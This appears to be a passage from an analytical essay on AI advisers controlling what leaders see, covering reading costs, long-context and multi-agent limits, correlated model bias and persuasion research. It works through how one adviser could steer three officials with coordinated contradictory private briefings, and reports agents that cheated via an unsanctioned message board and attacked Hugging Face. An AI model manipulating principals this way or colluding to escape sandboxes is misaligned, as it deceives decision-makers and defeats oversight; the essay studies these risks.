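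Howard Baker, who replaced Regan, offered a little evidence of what happens on days without a quarrel. He said that every day someone at the senior staff meeting told him something he had not known, and he valued this as an early warning system. His account suggests that even an experienced chief with the president's full support constantly missed things, although he did not say how many of them mattered or whether Reagan had already heard about them.

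A better test would follow one president and one chief of staff through busy and quiet weeks. Researchers could count the papers in the president's outbox that had never passed through the inbox, then compare ordinary weeks with weeks when the chief was travelling or the volume of paper doubled. The president's general preferences would change little from week to week, so a higher count in the busy weeks would point to the chief's limited attention. It would not be conclusive, because a president tired of waiting for papers may also be more willing to get them some other way.

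## Which human limits an AI adviser lacks and which limits it has

Premise 5 is that an AI adviser lacks the attention limit. This could mean that the system doesn't tire, can read nearly everything sent to the principal, can do many tasks at once, or can use copies of itself where a human gatekeeper has to rely on deputies. An adviser could have some of these advantages without the others. A tireless system might still overlook a warning on page 400, and a thousand copies might each read part of the warning without working out what it means.

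### An automated firm

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the boldest version of all four claims in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines a company in which every worker and manager is an AI system, using Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as his example. The human Pichai can't directly oversee 200,000 employees, hundreds of products and millions of customers, but the bandwidth of an "AI Sundar" would be "capped only by the number of TPUs you give him to run on" (Google's AI chips). Copies of it would replace all 30,000 middle managers, review every proposed change to the company's code, and answer every customer.

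A central copy would also absorb what all the others had learned. Patel expects copies to exchange their internal representations directly instead of putting them into words, so they would almost never misunderstand one another. Adding layers of managers would then cause almost no control loss.

Patel was only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how such firms will work. He was also writing about future systems that can do basically anything a person can, so the failures of present systems do not refute him. But those failures count against premise 5 if it is about advisers a leader could use now.

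The essay also identifies a danger for the firm's shareholders, who would know roughly as little as they do today while the AI managers would suddenly know everything. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser would then decide whenever the principal did not know the facts.

Critics replied that the essay underrates the cost of computing. One reader estimated that all the AI computing clusters in the United States could run perhaps a few tens of millions of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps) at once. If the figure is 20 to 50 million, one company with a million AI engineers would use 2 to 5 per cent of the total. The reader added that a firm with a fixed budget gains less from copying agents than it seems. Two agents may finish sooner than one, but each has only half the computing, and they use some of it to communicate.

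Patel agrees that computing power would be the limit, and expects firms to spend most of it on their most valuable decisions. He thinks running an AI chief executive could be worth $100 billion a year to Google. The objection is therefore serious for an economy full of automated firms, but less so for a gatekeeper, who has far less to read than Google has to manage.

### What reading costs

AI companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. Three English words come to about four tokens, so 1,000 documents of 1,500 words each contain about two million tokens. At an assumed price of $4 per million input tokens, reading them all once costs $8. Reading that many every day would cost $2,000 over 250 working days. Prices vary widely between models, but even at ten times that price, a day's reading would cost $80.

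A person would need much longer. At 250 words a minute, which is about the usual speed, a gatekeeper would finish 60 of these documents in a six-hour day and all 1,000 in 100 hours. The imaginary gatekeeper who spends three minutes on each item would have to read them at 500 words a minute.

It would also be affordable for a model to read all the public's letters. If each of the 100,000 e-mails that reached the Obama White House every day had 300 words, a model could process a day's e-mails for about $160. The office could then find every e-mail about a particular problem instead of relying on the several hundred that its staff marked as samples.

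A single pass may be enough to sort or summarise a document, but careful analysis costs more. Models tend to do better on hard questions if they write out their reasoning first, and companies typically charge several times more for each token a model writes than for each token it reads. Writing 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each document, at $20 per million tokens, would add $40 to the daily bill.

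An agent that searches for further evidence, checks its draft and returns to the original also rereads much of the same text. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the AI company Anthropic that agents use 15 times more tokens. If that multiple applied to the day's papers, processing them would cost $120 instead of $8.

Looking for connections between documents can be far more expensive. A model that read each of the 499,500 possible pairs separately would process about two billion tokens, at a cost of roughly $8,000 a day. The office could instead divide the documents into five groups of 200 and give the model two groups at a time. This takes ten inputs of 800,000 tokens each and costs $32, and every pair of documents appears together at least once. The model would still have to detect that two of the 400 documents in an input are related.

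### Fatigue and long inputs

A model does not get tired as the day goes on. If the office submits each document separately, the model treats the thousandth the same way as the first. This is the least doubtful of the four claims.

However, a model's accuracy often falls as its input gets longer. A model's context window, the most text it can take in at once, holds a million tokens or more in some recent models. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to one million tokens. The tasks included finding related passages, adding up scattered facts, answering questions from documents and understanding code.

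Huang and colleagues averaged each model's scores over lengths up to 128,000 tokens, then over lengths up to a million. On the overall measure, the second average was typically 24.3 per cent lower. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, at 8.5 per cent, while one version of GLM-4.7 lost 60.5 per cent.

The losses also depended heavily on the task. When GPT-5.2 had to trace eight related passages through a long text, its average fell from 88 to 47 out of 100, which implies an average of about 42 for lengths between 128,000 and a million tokens. Yet the same model still scored 98 at learning a task from examples in its input. Some of the losses may have occurred because the researchers cut out the middle of texts that were too long for a model to accept.

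An office could stay within 128,000 tokens by submitting 64 documents at a time, but even that may be too many for some models. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses from a fixed set of answers, all lost accuracy beyond 16,000 tokens, the length of eight of the documents. Jev's accuracy was 93.5 per cent on inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and 74.5 per cent at around 20,000. All three models also made least use of evidence in the middle of the input. An official who chose the order of the documents might therefore be able to get one overlooked by placing it in the middle.

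Long inputs hurt a model's performance more when the question is hard. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, did well on inputs of 128,000 tokens or more, but their scores fell sharply on harder versions of the tasks. A test in which a model only has to find one odd sentence in a long report may therefore overstate how well it would handle a policy question.

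Longer inputs can also lead models to make things up. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models' answers about sets of documents at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss of accuracy at the longer length was 10.4 percentage points. Most models also became more likely to answer questions about things that were not in the documents. GLM 4.5 Air, for instance, invented answers to 3.4 per cent of such questions at 32,000 tokens and 12.4 per cent at 128,000. One model showed no decline, so the problem seems avoidable.

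Submitting documents one at a time avoids most of these problems, but the model then cannot connect a routine report to yesterday's cable. The office could have it take notes on each document and then read the notes together, but this is uncertainty absorption again, because the model would be using its notes in place of the evidence. The notes will probably omit a detail that seems unimportant in the report alone, even if that detail connects the report to the cable.

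These limits don't make the AI adviser a worse reader than a person. If it missed a quarter of the day's 20 important papers, it would still catch 15, while the human gatekeeper who sorted papers at a glance might reach only nine. An AI adviser could realistically read nearly everything if that means judging each paper on its own, but it is much less certain to see what the papers mean together.

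### When agents have to work together

Doing many tasks at once is easy when the tasks are independent. A thousand agents can summarise a thousand documents at the same time without knowing what the others are doing. The difficulty starts when their tasks depend on one another, as it does with human subordinates.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, giving both the same total computing budget. In one set, on financial analysis, several agents could search different sources at once and report to a coordinator. In another, agents made objects in the game Minecraft. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object in three steps. A team split this into separate jobs for researching the recipe, checking the materials and crafting, and spent much of its budget on messages.

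Programmers face a similar problem when they change the same code. For *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026) wrote 155 pairs of requests for code changes. In some pairs the two changes had to fit together. In others the obvious ways of making them conflicted, but a careful programmer could satisfy both requests. They gave both requests to one agent, or one each to two agents that worked at the same time with no information about each other.

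In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each agent a different person to serve and compared these agents with one coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. In another, patients' agents sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and in the harder version the facts about a patient arrived over several calls.

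*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested the largest teams, giving up to 1,024 agents six hours to rebuild a complex program from scratch. The agents had no central coordinator. They announced which part of the work they were taking, shared what they found, and merged their code.

| Study | Task | Model | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Financial analysis | Average of nine | 34.9% | 63.1% with a coordinator |
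| Kim and colleagues | Making objects in Minecraft | Average of nine | 56.8% | 17.0% to 34.6% |
| Mediratta and colleagues | Code changes that must fit together | Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 57% |
| Mediratta and colleagues | Code changes that conflict | Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 16% |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Sharing a computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Clinic, scattered facts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.6% | 56.9% |
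| Zhan and colleagues | Rebuilding the program pandoc | GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.9% | 55.1% with 1,024 agents |

The rows use different scoring methods, so only the two scores within a row are comparable. In the pandoc test, every team had the same amount of time but not the same computing power. Using 1,024 agents instead of one multiplied the score by only 1.6, and most of the gain had already appeared with 128 agents, which scored 50.9 per cent. That is an inefficient use of computing power if it is scarce, but a president with an hour to decide may think the higher score is worth it.

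Gathering facts for a briefing resembles the financial task, since agents can search different sources separately. Writing twenty briefings that all steer the principal towards the same choice is more like changing shared code, because a mistake in one briefing can expose the slant in another. Mediratta and colleagues found that telling the agents about each other did not help significantly, and that letting them exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. The agents usually discussed the right things, but they sometimes read messages too late or not at all, or agreed on a design and then didn't follow it.

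These coordination problems have lasted through several generations of models. *CooperBench* (2026), which appeared ten months before the work of Mediratta and colleagues, also found that two coding agents did worse than one with the same workload, for every model it tested. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning by teams of two to four agents, found that performance fell modestly on average as teams grew, but the size of the drop varied a good deal between models.

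Larger teams of AI agents, like large human committees, can also have many members that do nothing. When Paliskara and colleagues increased the number of agents sharing a budget from four to sixteen, the proportion of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82 to 25 per cent.

Some of these failures were easy to fix. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the success rate of the Claude Opus 5 team from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the coordinator. The instructions told agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on relevant facts regardless of who supplied them, and make the booking before the call ended. An AI adviser's agents would also serve one principal instead of many competing users, which should make coordination easier. Coordination is a real difficulty, but these results don't establish that it is a lasting limit.

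### Whether copies act as one

Copies of a model have the same training, so a gatekeeper is less likely to find one zealot among them than among human deputies. But the copies may see different documents, and a model can give different answers to the same question.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether copies of a model can combine what they know. It divided a set of data equally among 2 to 100 copies and asked for answers that depended on all of it. In the simplest tasks, such as finding the largest number, one copy could collect the others' results. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole set, any copy might need data from any other.

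The best of the three models, DeepSeek-V3.1, had an average success rate of 36.9 per cent. Its rate was 62 per cent on the simplest tasks and 12 per cent on the hardest, where it fell to zero with 50 or more copies. The copies often exchanged enough information but failed to combine it. All three were open models from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the result suggests that dividing a long document among copies may not be enough for an office to get around a limited context window.

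A related test examines whether a group uses a crucial fact that only one member knows. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025), four GPT-4.1 agents had seven facts in common, and each also had one critical fact that the others lacked. The agents relied mostly on the common facts and failed to bring up the rest, although they did well when each agent had all the facts. *Consilience* (2026) reports that, across 15 models, larger models and better reasoners were not reliably better at pooling information.

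Some AI agents do not share information even when asked. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), o3 and GPT-5-mini often failed to send information that other agents had requested, although they would have lost nothing by sharing it. A gatekeeper who replaced deputies with copies could therefore still miss a warning that one of the copies had read.

A group of copies may also behave less ethically than a single copy would. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared simulated consulting and software firms staffed by AI agents with single agents given the same tasks. The firms did better on business goals but worse on ethics. Single agents refused more often, while in the firms one agent would make a proposal and others with different specialisms would improve on it. A group might therefore help mislead a principal even if a single copy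 refuses when tested.

Copies may well be less likely than human deputies to give a secret away by refusing. The ten human deputies, who each refused independently with probability 0.05, had a 60 per cent chance of all complying. Suppose that copies of a model never refuse nine-tenths of instructions, and that each copy independently refuses the other tenth half the time. Each copy still refuses 5 per cent of instructions overall, but the chance that all ten comply is 90 per cent, because the refusals are concentrated on the same instructions.

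Obedient copies can still pass on a mistake. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that a subtle misunderstanding can spread quickly through a long chain of agents if each one carries out any request that does not break an explicit rule. They recommend that agents sometimes stop to question a request or ask a person to check it. An AI adviser can thus have a version of control loss even if no copy is disloyal.

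In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents acted together without anyone planning it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a difficult cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agents worked in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments). But according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, about 1,200 of them used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes it as a coordinated attack that lasted several days. The incident shows that hundreds of agents can organise themselves around a goal that nobody gave them. It does not show that copies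 act as one, since about 500 agents on the board did not join the attack, and a single unplanned event is not enough to explain why.

### What the system is connected to

An AI adviser can directly shape only the information flows it has access to, so once it reads well, more access matters much more than better reading. If its flows carry 40 per cent of the information that matters to a principal, and it handles 95 per cent of that information well, its coverage by weight is 38 per cent. Perfect reading would raise this to only 40 per cent, while access to flows carrying another 20 per cent would raise it to 57 per cent.

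In Porter and Nohria's study, a chief executive attended 45 hours of meetings each week. At 150 words a minute, transcripts of those meetings would come to about 540,000 tokens, which a model could process for a little over $2. But someone has to record the meetings first, and people may save their frankest remarks for a corridor or a private phone call.

Most publicly known uses of AI by leaders are narrower than a gatekeeper's job. In March 2025 New Scientist published questions that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT. He wanted to know why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what various scientific terms meant. In August 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often used AI tools for a second opinion. His spokesman said he did not give them sensitive information.

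Both men asked their own questions, so the systems could influence the answers but could not hold back a memo. This kind of use may weaken a human gatekeeper, because the principal can get a second view without asking the staff. But the principal has to think to ask, and a chatbot with no access to government files cannot reveal an option that officials left out because of confidential figures.

Officials also use AI before papers reach a minister. The British government built a tool called Redbox to help civil servants summarise documents and draft briefings. Another tool, Consult, sorts responses to public consultations into themes. In 2025 the Scottish Government used it on more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures, and officials checked the results. Such a tool can affect what a minister reads even if it has no connection to the minister's office, because an official may copy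 its summary into a memo. But each official can correct the draft, and others may not use the tool.

Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, has tried something closer to an AI gatekeeper. Bloomberg reported in May 2025 that he used the company's Copilot software to summarise his messages, and at least ten specialised agents for work such as research and meeting preparation. Microsoft sells Copilot, so Nadella has a reason to advertise how much he uses it. Even so, the example shows that a leader can connect one system to several important flows of information if the organisation already keeps them on the same software.

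Not every leader works only through official files. An AI system connected to the White House staff secretary's files could read every decision memo meant for Donald Trump but miss the articles that Natalie Harp prints for him and the calls he makes from his private quarters.

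## What changes when one adviser shapes every briefing

A principal who hears from five human briefers has some protection even if none of them is especially honest or careful. If one plays down a risk, another may mention it, and the disagreement gives the principal a reason to ask questions. An AI adviser with access to the right files could write all five briefings in a few minutes, but they would be much less likely to contradict one another.

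The same slant could appear in every briefing because the system has a bias nobody chose, or because someone is using the system to steer the principal. An unintended bias tends to push every reader the same way. A manipulator can also tell different readers different things to bring about a single result, which can be much more effective.

### Five briefings with one author

Suppose each of five briefings has a 1 in 10 chance of playing down the cost of a tax cut. If five authors write one each and their errors are independent, the chance that all five briefings play down the cost is 1 in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If one author writes all five, and any slant in one appears in all of them, the chance is 1 in 10.

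| | Five independent authors | One author |
|---|---|---|
| No briefing has the slant | 59% | 90% |
| Some briefings have it and some do not | 41% | 0% |
| All five have it | 0.001% | 10% |

Both columns average half a slanted briefing out of five. A single author is less likely to produce any slanted briefings (10 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent), so if one misleading memo is enough to do the damage, the principal may be safer with one author. But keeping a fact from the principal takes a slant in all five briefings, and that is 10,000 times as likely with a single author.

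Human briefers are not independent either, since they read the same cables and go to the same meetings. Suppose each of the five has a one in ten chance of slanting a briefing, and that in one case in ten a shared influence decides whether they all do, while in the rest they err separately. All five would then have the slant about once in 100 cases, because 0.1 × 0.1 is 0.01 and the independent cases add almost nothing. If a shared influence decided half of all cases, it would happen about once in twenty. Replacing the five with one AI author that is as likely to slant as each of them would therefore multiply the risk by ten or by two, rather than by the 10,000 that full independence implies, so the change adds less risk where the briefers already think alike.

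A principal may also read too much into agreement between briefings. Suppose the question has a yes or no answer, the principal starts out undecided, and each briefing is right 80 per cent of the time, or four times as often as it is wrong. If five independent briefings agree, they are 1,024 times (4⁵) as likely to be right as wrong, and the principal can be 99.9 per cent confident. If they agree because one person wrote all five, they are no stronger evidence than a single briefing, and the principal should be only 80 per cent confident.

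Using a different AI model for each of five briefings would not restore the briefings' independence if the models all relied on one search tool. Suppose the tool has a 10 per cent chance of missing an important document, and each model has an independent 20 per cent chance of overlooking the document when the tool does find it. All five briefings would then omit the document about 10.03 per cent of the time, and the models' own oversights would account for only 0.03 percentage points of that.

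### Biases that nobody chose for the principal

A vendor can give a model a consistent slant without having any particular principal in mind. Vendors train their models towards values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. Park compared Meta's Llama model before and after this training, and also tested commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one set of tests, with 20 two-option scenarios, the trained Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to. The commercial models were about as rigid or more so.

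Park uses a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions to calculate how far a model has to shift for its recommendation to reverse. If the model recommends an option in 90 per cent of runs under neutral wording, lowering that rate to 50 per cent takes a shift of 0.51 units. If the rate starts at 99 per cent, the shift is 1.61 units, about three times as large. An office can reword its instructions but cannot increase the shift that the vendor's training allows.

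Alignment also changed how the models ranked stakeholders' interests. If a company used one model to draft briefings for its finance, legal and personnel chiefs, the same ranking could affect all three briefings, and the chief executive might mistake it for a consensus among the chiefs. Park tested the models' recommendations in invented scenarios, so the results do not show how often an executive would follow them.

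Switching to another vendor may help less than expected, because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues examined the errors of more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among three wrong answers. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. These were mostly test questions with known answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about policy advice, where a shared error would be harder to recognise.

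There is also some evidence that AI summaries affect readers' judgements when nobody intends to persuade them. In 2025, Alessa, McAuley and colleagues had 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of reviews. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent for readers of the originals. The effect was large, but the sample was small and the decisions were about products such as headsets. A minister whose officials know the subject has more ways to notice an overly positive summary, though perhaps less time to read the original.

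Even a small bias can matter if it affects enough people. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) describes an evenly divided electorate in which someone can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent. This is very little power over any one voter but may be enough to decide the election. The effect on a committee is weaker. If 101 members each vote for a motion with probability 0.5, it passes half the time. A bias that raises each probability to 0.52 increases this to about 66 per cent.

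But an unintended bias does not necessarily give anyone power. Lazar suggests that something very likely has power over a person if it can substantially affect them, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. A vendor that does not know about a bias cannot aim it at a particular decision, just as a gatekeeper cannot aim an unread backlog. Such a bias may lead a government badly astray, but it is weak evidence that an AI adviser, or the company behind it, would have more real authority than a chief of staff. That would be true only if someone, or the system itself, could direct the bias.

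### How to persuade three officials

Persuasion can work even on people who know someone is trying to persuade them. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the full outcome.

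Without any evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30 per cent. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

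Suppose, using the same numbers, that 100 proposals come before three officials, who decide by majority, and 30 of the proposals are good. Each official backs a proposal if, judging only by their own briefing, it seems at least 50 per cent likely to be good. The officials know how often the briefings are favourable for good proposals and for bad ones. Someone has set up an AI adviser to get as many proposals approved as possible.

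If all three officials read the same briefing on each proposal, the adviser can write favourable briefings for all 30 good proposals and 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of these 60 proposals are good, which is just enough for the officials to back them. The adviser can't get more than 60 approvals this way, because one more favourable briefing for a bad proposal would push the good share below half and the officials would stop believing any of the favourable briefings.

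The adviser could instead write each official a private briefing, without coordinating the three. Each official can again receive favourable briefings on at most 30 of the 70 bad proposals, so each bad proposal has a 3/7 chance of a favourable briefing to any given official. It passes if at least two of the three briefings are favourable. The probability of exactly two is 3 × (3/7)² × (4/7), or about 0.315, and the probability of all three is (3/7)³, or about 0.079. The total is about 0.394, so about 27.6 of the bad proposals pass. With the 30 good ones, the officials approve about 58 proposals.

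Coordinated private briefings work much better for the adviser. Three officials who can each receive 30 favourable briefings about bad proposals can receive 90 between them. A bad proposal needs only two votes, so the adviser sends favourable briefings to two officials and an unfavourable one to the third, and varies which official gets the unfavourable one. The 90 favourable briefings are enough to pass 45 bad proposals. All 30 good proposals also pass, for a total of 75 approvals.

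The three schemes use the same number of favourable briefings but waste different numbers of them. A shared briefing persuades a third official whose vote is unnecessary, which wastes 30 of the 90. Uncoordinated briefings waste about 35, mostly on bad proposals that win only one vote. Coordinated briefings waste none. Coordination therefore gives the adviser more power without the adviser writing more or being more convincing to any one official.

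Zhang (2024) reports in *Persuasion in Networks* that Wang's earlier study of voting also found shared signals better for the persuader than independent private ones. The gain from coordination can be much larger than in the example with three officials. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) gives an example of an election with seven voters in which well-designed private messages always win for the persuader's candidate and no public message can ever do so.

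The gain is greater for committees larger than the one in the three-official example. Five officials can receive 150 favourable briefings about bad proposals, and each bad proposal needs three to pass, so 50 pass and total approvals rise to 80. For a very large committee, the total approaches 90. But if the three officials must be unanimous, every bad proposal needs three favourable briefings, and private messages win no more approvals than a shared one.

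The adviser gains even more if one official already supports the proposals. Zhang gives the example of a drug company that would like to send trial results to sceptical customers but not to those who already believe in the drug, since a bad result could only put believers off. If one of the three officials would vote yes without a briefing, the adviser doesn't need to brief that official. It then needs just one of the other two to vote yes. Between them, those two can receive favourable briefings on 60 bad proposals, which pass along with the 30 good ones, for a total of 90 approvals.

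### When the officials talk to each other

The coordinated scheme fails if the officials compare briefings. No official ever receives an unfavourable briefing about a good proposal, so a single unfavourable briefing proves that a proposal is bad. Each of the 45 bad proposals that passed had one. If the officials always compared briefings, only the 30 good proposals would pass.

| Scheme | Approved if nobody compares | Approved if all three compare |
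|---|---|---|
| One shared briefing | 60% | 60% |
| Private briefings, uncoordinated | 58% | 36% |
| Private briefings, coordinated | 75% | 30% |

If only two of the officials compare briefings, the result is in between. Both happen to have the favourable briefing on a third of the 45 bad proposals, so 15 of these still pass and the total is 45.

An adviser that expects the officials to compare briefings can do better by going back to one shared briefing, which leaves no contradictions for them to find. Comparison therefore protects the officials from contradictory stories but not from a single misleading one, and it cuts a well-informed adviser's approvals from 75 to 60 but no lower.

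In *Persuading communicating voters*, people in a network can see their neighbours' messages but not everyone's. In many cases this extra information does not reduce the persuader's gain, and the gain does not always fall steadily as the network changes. In Zhang's model, people pass a message on only if it has persuaded them. The persuader usually does no better by sending messages through the network than by telling everyone the same thing, because messages meant for sceptics also reach believers. Using the network can be better when the sceptics are much better connected than the believers, or when the persuader wants to avoid risk.

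Officials could also protect themselves by considering when their votes matter. Under the coordinated scheme, all three officials vote for a good proposal, so no single vote changes the result. A bad proposal passes with exactly two votes, so each is decisive. An official with a favourable briefing can therefore change the outcome only when the proposal is bad, and should vote against it if the others are following their briefings. In *Persuading Strategic Voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020) prove more generally that, under the persuader's best private scheme, it is in no voter's interest simply to vote as their message suggests.

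That kind of reasoning can also go wrong. In *Persuading sincere and strategic voters*, Kerman, Herings and Karos show that the persuader's best outcome among strategic voters has everyone voting yes whatever their messages contain. If everyone else is voting yes, one person's no makes no difference, so nobody has a reason to change. They call this outcome unappealing and focus on people who vote according to their beliefs, which is probably closer to how most officials behave.

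Chan, Li and Wang reach a related result in *Discriminatory Persuasion* (2015) for voters who differ in how much persuading they need. The best scheme creates several possible winning coalitions, and a voter who belongs to more than one cannot tell from her own message which has formed. The three-official example has three such coalitions, one for each pair.

All these results assume, as Kamenica and Gentzkow do, that the persuader cannot distort or conceal a result once it is known. This assumption often fails in real offices. If the adviser could write a favourable briefing for every proposal and the officials realised this, they would learn nothing from a favourable briefing and would reject everything. So a manipulative adviser has to deliver bad news quite often, and does so for 40 of the 100 proposals even in the shared scheme.

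If the officials wrongly trust the adviser to be accurate, it can get all 100 proposals approved, at least for a while. They might become suspicious when far more than 30 proposals get favourable briefings, or when the bad ones fail. But a policy's failures can take years to appear, and by then the officials may have moved to other jobs.

A human gatekeeper could easily write three contradictory briefings about one proposal. Doing this for 100 proposals would take 300 briefings, or 150 hours at half an hour each, and someone would have to remember which official heard what. Deputies could share the work, but they would also be witnesses. A single AI system could write all 300 briefings and keep one record of what it had told everyone, which avoids most of the coordination problems that separate agents have. Its advantage is therefore largest when there are many decisions and the manipulation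 has to stay secret.

### How persuasive AI systems are in experiments

The mathematics assumes that officials update their beliefs perfectly, but experiments can test how real people respond. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

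The human persuaders included members of the public, winners of an online persuasion tournament, elite debaters and professional canvassers. Some of the debaters were former world champions, and they chose the issues and received about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, compared with the control group | AI's advantage over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
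| Tournament winners | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

During coaching, the debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 318 estimates of individual humans' persuasiveness was reliably higher than the AI average.

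The AI systems also changed what people did with real money. In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims.

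Participants were also poor at recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. A president's staff could check a briefing's claims, as the offices on a staff secretary's circulation list do, but checking 37 claims takes longer than checking 12.

The study measures deliberate persuasion of one person by one system, so it is evidence about volume, not coordination. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to different kinds of human persuader. If the three officials all initially opposed a proposal and responded independently at these rates, a majority would change sides 47 per cent of the time with the AI and 15 to 27 per cent of the time with humans. A majority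 vote would therefore enlarge the AI's advantage even without contradictory briefings.

Leaders with staff differ from these participants in ways that probably make them harder to persuade. The participants were online survey-takers who were paid about £12 an hour, had no one to consult, and were talking to strangers about issues they did not have to decide. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was slightly smaller among people who knew relatively much about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7.0 points). A minister's trusted adviser may also be more persuasive than any stranger, as Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge.

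A leader may also read only short summaries, which gives an AI adviser less opportunity to persuade through the sheer number of its claims. A staff secretary's one-page cover note has no room for 37 claims, and the AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when it had to be brief and slow. The adviser could still decide which few claims to include.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people who answered a follow-up survey had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they found no lasting effect on giving. This fading matters less when a leader decides within an hour of the briefing and cannot easily reverse the decision. An adviser that briefs the same leader every morning might also renew the effect before it fades, but the researchers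 did not test repeated persuasion.

### The Chancellor Trap

A system can also influence decisions by controlling which documents people see and what the first draft recommends, without out-arguing anyone. Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that governments could gradually lose control to AI systems this way, much as Chinese emperors lost control to the officials who handled their paperwork. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the emperors kept formal authority but lost real authority.

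One of Niu's examples concerns routing, or who decides where documents go and in what order. After a major rebellion, Tang emperors used eunuchs at the inner court to send military orders faster than the regular civil service could. The eunuchs began as messengers but gradually gained the authority to put some reports ahead of others. This meant they could influence the emperor's decisions without forging anything. If a report of famine reached him only after he had approved a military campaign, the famine could not affect his decision.

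Niu sees a modern equivalent in AI systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. The search tool scores each document for its similarity to the question and passes only the few highest-scoring ones to the model. A report that describes a problem in unusual language may score too low to reach the model or the official it briefs. This can happen without anyone intending it. Since many officials may use the same tool, they could all miss the same report.

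In Niu's example of drafting, the Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to concentrate power in his own hands, but no emperor could read everything that now came to him. Secretaries began to attach a proposed response to each document. The emperor could reject it, but then he had to work out an answer himself. According to a history that Niu quotes, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed. A fluent AI draft may have the same effect on a busy official, because approving it is much quicker than checking it against the sources.

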